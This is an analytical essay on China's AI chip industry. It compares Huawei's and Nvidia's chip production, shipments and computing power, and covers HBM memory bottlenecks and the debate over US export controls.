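The South China Morning Post's *Taiwanese engineers lured to mainland China as chip makers go into overdrive* reported that about 400,000 people worked in China's chip industry at the end of 2017, and that two state-run institutions estimated it would need 720,000 by 2020. The 3,000 or so Taiwanese engineers who had reportedly moved by 2019 would have been less than 1 percent of the 2017 workforce. Because many took senior positions, recruits could have an influence out of proportion to their numbers, but they could not have filled a gap of 320,000.

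The shortage has persisted. An industry white paper that a Shanghai training alliance cited in May 2024 put it at 300,000, according to Zhang's *芯片人才市场“两头难”* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An English version, Yicai Global's *China's Chip Talent Market Splits as Experience Trumps Degrees*, uses data from the recruitment site Liepin for the first nine months of 2026:

| Type of job | Growth in new postings | Average salary offered |
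|---|---|---|
| All chip jobs | 22.2% | 291,900 yuan ($43,700) |
| Advanced packaging | 134.6% | 422,400 yuan ($63,300) |
| Chiplets | 211.2% | 649,500 yuan ($97,300) |

Chiplets are small dies that designers combine in one package. The AI chip company Enflame offered up to 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) for an architect with more than ten years' experience who could connect them. An employee of another AI chip company estimated that only 200 to 300 people in the country were qualified, and that leading companies already employed most of them. The employee also expected a shortage, over the next three to five years, of engineers who can design connections to high-bandwidth memory.

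Graduates, meanwhile, are having more trouble finding work. DIGITIMES's *China's AI talent demand spreads into chips, rare earths, and new materials* (2026) reports that chips and manufacturing are attracting more of them as pay in these fields improves. But employers want experience, and universities struggle to provide it. A recent microelectronics graduate told Zhang that taping out even one digital chip on a reasonably modern process costs a student project more than 300,000 yuan ($45,000). He earned his doctorate at a leading Chinese university and joined a large, unnamed internet company.

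The graduate also said AI could now write 80 to 90 percent of the code for the upper levels of a chip design, so he expected companies to need fewer junior programmers. He thought AI was much less able to replace people who work on materials, transistors and basic circuits. If he is right, the shortage of designers may ease sooner than the shortage of process engineers. Yicai Global's sources say an engineer needs three to five years of project work to become fully capable, so a graduate hired in 2026 will reach that point between 2029 and 2031.

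## How many chips result, and whether the gap is widening

Tobin's *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (2026) cites an estimate by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies would make 2 percent as many AI chips as foreign firms in 2026. Eight months later, the research firm IDC found that Huawei alone had supplied 28 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year. Both figures can be right, because Fist compared Chinese production with the rest of the world's and probably adjusted for speed, while IDC counted all chips delivered in China equally, regardless of speed.

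### Four ways to count chips

Production is the number of finished chips a company makes in a given period. Shipments are the chips it delivers to customers, which may come from stock or contain parts that another company made years earlier. Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. That speed is usually the manufacturer's rated peak, which real programs rarely reach.

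Analysts often add up different chip models by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined speed. In FP8, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second and Huawei's Ascend 950 about 1,000, so each 950 counts as roughly half an H100.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Epoch AI |
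| Chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | 678,000 | IDC |
| Total computing power, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Speed of best chip, FP4 | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | rated peak |

Huawei's output is a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips, but the combined computing power of those chips is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

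### Shipments in China

TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises the IDC report, which Reuters saw in October. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent.

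If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34 percent of the market and Huawei's 572,000 were 28 percent, the market was about 2 million chips and T-Head shipped about 140,000, give or take 10,000 for rounding. T-Head's own announcements suggest a faster pace, with about 90,000 deliveries between February and April. Either T-Head delivered only about 50,000 in the rest of the half-year, or IDC counts differently.

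Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* gives IDC's figures for the whole of 2025, which allow a comparison:

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market | about 4 million | about 2 million |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head | 265,000 (7%) | about 140,000 (7%) |

The market hardly grew in number of chips. Nvidia's share fell by 21 percentage points and Huawei's rose by eight, so smaller suppliers together gained more than Huawei did. T-Head grew only as fast as the market. Chinese suppliers together held 41 percent of the market in 2025 and passed 50 percent in 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

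These shares don't show who supplied the most computing power. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. Few can have been H200s, since only a very small quantity had reached China by July. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, the slowed-down model for China, they would equal about 100,000 H100s. If all were B300s, they would equal about 1.5 million. Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 336,000 H100s at Epoch AI's average for Huawei's 2026 production. Huawei could therefore have supplied anywhere from about a fifth as much computing power as Nvidia to more than three times as much.

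Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found something closer to the first possibility for an earlier period. Measured by rated speed, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, because Nvidia stopped official exports after the US tightened its rules on the H20.

### What the 2 percent refers to

Fist's figure of 2 percent makes sense only if it takes chip speed into account, because China's share by simple count would be much higher. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, or about 13 percent of the world market.

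Tobin doesn't explain Fist's method, but his institute's own reports probably do. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put China's output at 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026. "US production" here means chips from American companies, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The calculation appears to have four steps:

1. Estimate how many advanced processor dies Chinese foundries can make, and how many HBM stacks Chinese memory makers can supply. The institute refers readers to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) for these estimates.
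2. Work out how many chips the scarcer of the two allows, since each chip needs both.
3. Convert the chips into B300-equivalents, using their rated speeds.
4. Divide by the output of American companies in the same unit.

In the Hudson Institute article *AI American Dream*, Feith cites the results as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's total is therefore 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the US figure, and Fist's 2 percent is near the top of that range.

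The Institute for Progress's later report, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), estimates that one million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as all the chips China could make in 2026. China's output would then equal about 250,000 H200s, or about 110,000 B300s in FP8, which is in the middle of the earlier range.

Fist also told Tobin that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory capacity as Chinese ones. He must have meant HBM, because CXMT alone earns 10 percent of the world's revenue from ordinary working memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. It assumes that Nvidia buys 52 percent of the world's HBM, and that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's much smaller output. On those assumptions, total foreign production would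 be about 108 times Chinese production. That is well above Fist's 70, but a difference of this size is not surprising when Chinese production is only just beginning.

### Chips that contain foreign parts

Huawei can ship more chips than China's factories could support because it still has foreign memory. Epoch AI's model starts with the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the US controls took effect and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used them to make about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, which need four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, which need eight. A fifth of the packages failed, so this took about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stock for 150,000 more.

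Epoch AI then estimates what Huawei will make in 2026 from each source of memory. The last column converts the chips at their rated speeds:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign stock | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
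| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and they provide 43 percent of the computing power. Some of the 910Cs may also contain processor dies from TSMC. IDC counts all of these as Huawei shipments, which is reasonable for measuring market share but overstates what China can produce alone. Without foreign HBM, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, it would be 0.5 percent.

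The estimate for smuggled memory is the weakest part of the table. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The total is better supported because it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. To reach that number, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, 60 percent more than in the first.

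Forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low before. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations collected the estimates for that year. The US Commerce Department had put China's output at 200,000 AI chips, people familiar with Huawei's plans had said 300,000 to 400,000, and SemiAnalysis had expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because memory was short. IDC later counted 812,000. Some of the forecasts may have covered only chips with Chinese parts, but the error is large enough to warrant caution about the 2026 estimates too.

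### A large share of a small market

Huawei has 28 percent of the Chinese market but a very small share of the world's computing power because the Chinese market is fairly small. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei also sells almost all of its chips in China, and they are slower than the ones Nvidia sells elsewhere. Its shipments in the first half of 2026 equalled about 3 percent of Nvidia's average half-yearly output worldwide.

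China also has more computing power than official sales suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Chinese companies also rent computing time from foreign data centres, which these estimates exclude.

### The gap between individual chips

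In December 2025, CFR compared the two companies' published roadmaps by total processing performance, the measure used in the US export rules. It found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI compared FP4 speeds in September 2026 and found similar ratios of 6.75 for the chips then on sale and about 17.5 for 2027.

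Both companies have since changed their plans. Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward from the end of 2027 to the first quarter. Nvidia's densest machines with its Rubin Ultra chip have reportedly slipped to 2028. The ratio now depends on which chips one compares:

| Nvidia chip | Huawei chip | FP4 speed, petaflops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Ascend 950 | 13.5 and 2 | 6.75 |
| Rubin | Ascend 950 | about 35 and 2 | about 17.5 |
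| Rubin | Ascend 960 | about 35 and 4 | about 9 |
| Rubin Ultra | Ascend 960 | 35 to 70 and 4 | 9 to 18 |

Rubin was due in the second half of 2026, so the gap may already be close to 17-fold. It should shrink to about ninefold if the 960DT arrives on time, then grow again with Rubin Ultra, whose final speed is uncertain. CFR's projection for late 2027 is therefore probably too high, though the gap would still be wider than when CFR published the projection.

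The speed gap also depends on the number format. In FP8, a B300 is only about 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950. The Institute for Progress noted in late 2025 that leading AI companies did not yet train large models in a way that benefited from the B300's full FP4 speed. The FP8 ratio was therefore more realistic for training at the time.

The Ascend 960 will be about as fast in FP8 as the H200, which dates from 2024, so Huawei will be roughly three years behind if it keeps to its schedule. Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030.

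Rated speeds still overstate the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, at least for older chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to CFR, although its rated speed is 80 percent of the H100's. Relative to Nvidia's chip, it therefore falls about a quarter short of its rated speed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

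Huawei's 950DT compares better with Nvidia's B300 once price is included. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that uses its chips mainly to generate answers could find the 950DT good value, if it could buy enough of them.

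### Whether catching up is getting harder

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It expects Huawei to make 1.9 times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but many of them will be 950s, each of which it rates as having less computing power than a 910C. On these estimates, Huawei's output is growing too slowly to keep its share of the world total.

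Huawei plans to release faster chips, but these will not necessarily add much to its total computing power. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. If the rest of the gain comes from using more silicon, each 970 will need about 3.3 times as much as a 950, and a wafer will yield less than a third as many chips. The computing power from each wafer would then rise by only 20 percent. Better circuit design or higher clock speeds could add to that, but larger packages are more likely to fail during assembly. Each new process also costs SMIC more because the company has no EUV machines.

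Memory poses a similar problem. The 960 has twice the speed of the 950DT and twice the memory. If memory limits production, Huawei can make only half as many 960s as 950DTs, and its total computing power stays the same. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and nine times as much in 2028. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from a Central European think tank, also identifies memory and lithography as China's main bottlenecks.

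Multiplying Nvidia's advantage in memory supply by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte gives its lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

- **2026:** 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197
- **2028:** 11 × 9 ≈ 99

By this measure the gap narrows by half, because CXMT and XMC increase production from a very low level. But Huawei's actual output in 2026 also includes chips with foreign memory and the 950PR, which probably uses no HBM. Epoch AI expects the stock of foreign memory to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output approached 100 million. Huawei's share would fall from nearly 4 percent to about 1 percent, even as China's own industry improved.

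Huawei could instead keep making chips with slower memory, although its roadmap doesn't include any after the 950PR, or it could find more foreign HBM. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

CFR expected a similar decline. In its high scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while its computing power as a share of Nvidia's falls from 5 percent to 4 and then 2. CFR called the 2025 chip figure very aggressive, but it turned out to be about right. Epoch AI's figure for 2026, 1.5 million, is halfway between CFR's middle and high scenarios. CFR assumed that all of Huawei's chips in 2027 would be 950s. If they were all 960s, Huawei's share that year would be 4 percent, but it would need far more memory.

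Chinese production could grow faster after 2028. In an optimistic scenario, China uses 600,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2030, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The Institute for Progress reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would also increase its production of Ascend processor dies about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026.

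Huawei's position is better for work that depends on memory speed. Measured by total memory bandwidth instead of computing power, its output with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

Supernodes help Huawei get more out of its chips, but they don't increase the number of chips. CFR calculated that even in its high scenario Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of its 384-chip machines and about 600 of its 8,192-chip machines by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks, though comparing these counts is misleading because one of the larger Huawei machines has as many chips as 114 Nvidia racks. The computing capacity of data centres is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

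Huawei's clearest advantage is assured demand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Chinese suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80 percent of the country's demand. Huawei can therefore expand without worrying much about whether customers would prefer Nvidia. Each large customer also finds faults in Huawei's software that the company can correct.

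Tobin is right that catching up has become harder, at least in total computing power and until about 2028. Huawei will make more and better chips, but its share of world output will probably fall unless it finds another source of memory.

### Whether export controls slow China or spur it

CFR argues that Huawei's position is evidence that the controls work. China has capable researchers, plenty of electricity and good data, so computing power is the main advantage the United States has left. CFR calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress says that, with enough H200s, Chinese laboratories could build training machines as powerful as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost.

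Opponents of the chip bans emphasise the market American companies lose. Jensen Huang has repeatedly complained that the restrictions forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that the bans give China a stronger economic incentive to improve its own chips. If Chinese chips become nearly as good as American ones, customers in other countries may build their AI systems entirely on Huawei's technology. The paper therefore argues for letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best.

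Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, notes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force. It also thinks scarcity encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Patel and colleagues likewise write that Chinese companies adapted, for example by processing users' requests in large batches, but that DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western hardware in 2025.

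China had been spending heavily on its chip industry for years before the first AI chip controls in 2022, so the timing alone doesn't show that the controls caused the faster production. The Institute for Progress argues that the Chinese government would keep promoting Chinese chips whatever the US government allowed, and that American chips would add to the supply of Chinese chips rather than replace them, because Huawei already sells everything it can make.

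What happened with the H200 partly supports this. After Washington allowed sales, Beijing let in only small numbers, so permission to buy American chips did not weaken its support for domestic ones. But supporters of the controls also misjudged Beijing. CFR considered China's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", yet Beijing then restricted the much better H200 for most of a year.

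Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of export control as one. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while banning sales of EUV machines and HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Market shares mostly reflect the chip ban, and total computing power mostly reflects the limits on machines and memory, so Huawei can gain on Nvidia within China while falling further behind it worldwide. Brookings' argument concerns chip sales, so one can accept it and still want to keep the limits on machines and memory.

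CSIS takes a position between the two sides. It concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts, and only if there is no large-scale smuggling and Huawei and SMIC cannot offer a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. There has probably been too much smuggling to meet the first condition. The second still holds for training the most advanced models, where Nvidia remains dominant, but much less for running finished models, since DeepSeek now serves users on Ascend chips.
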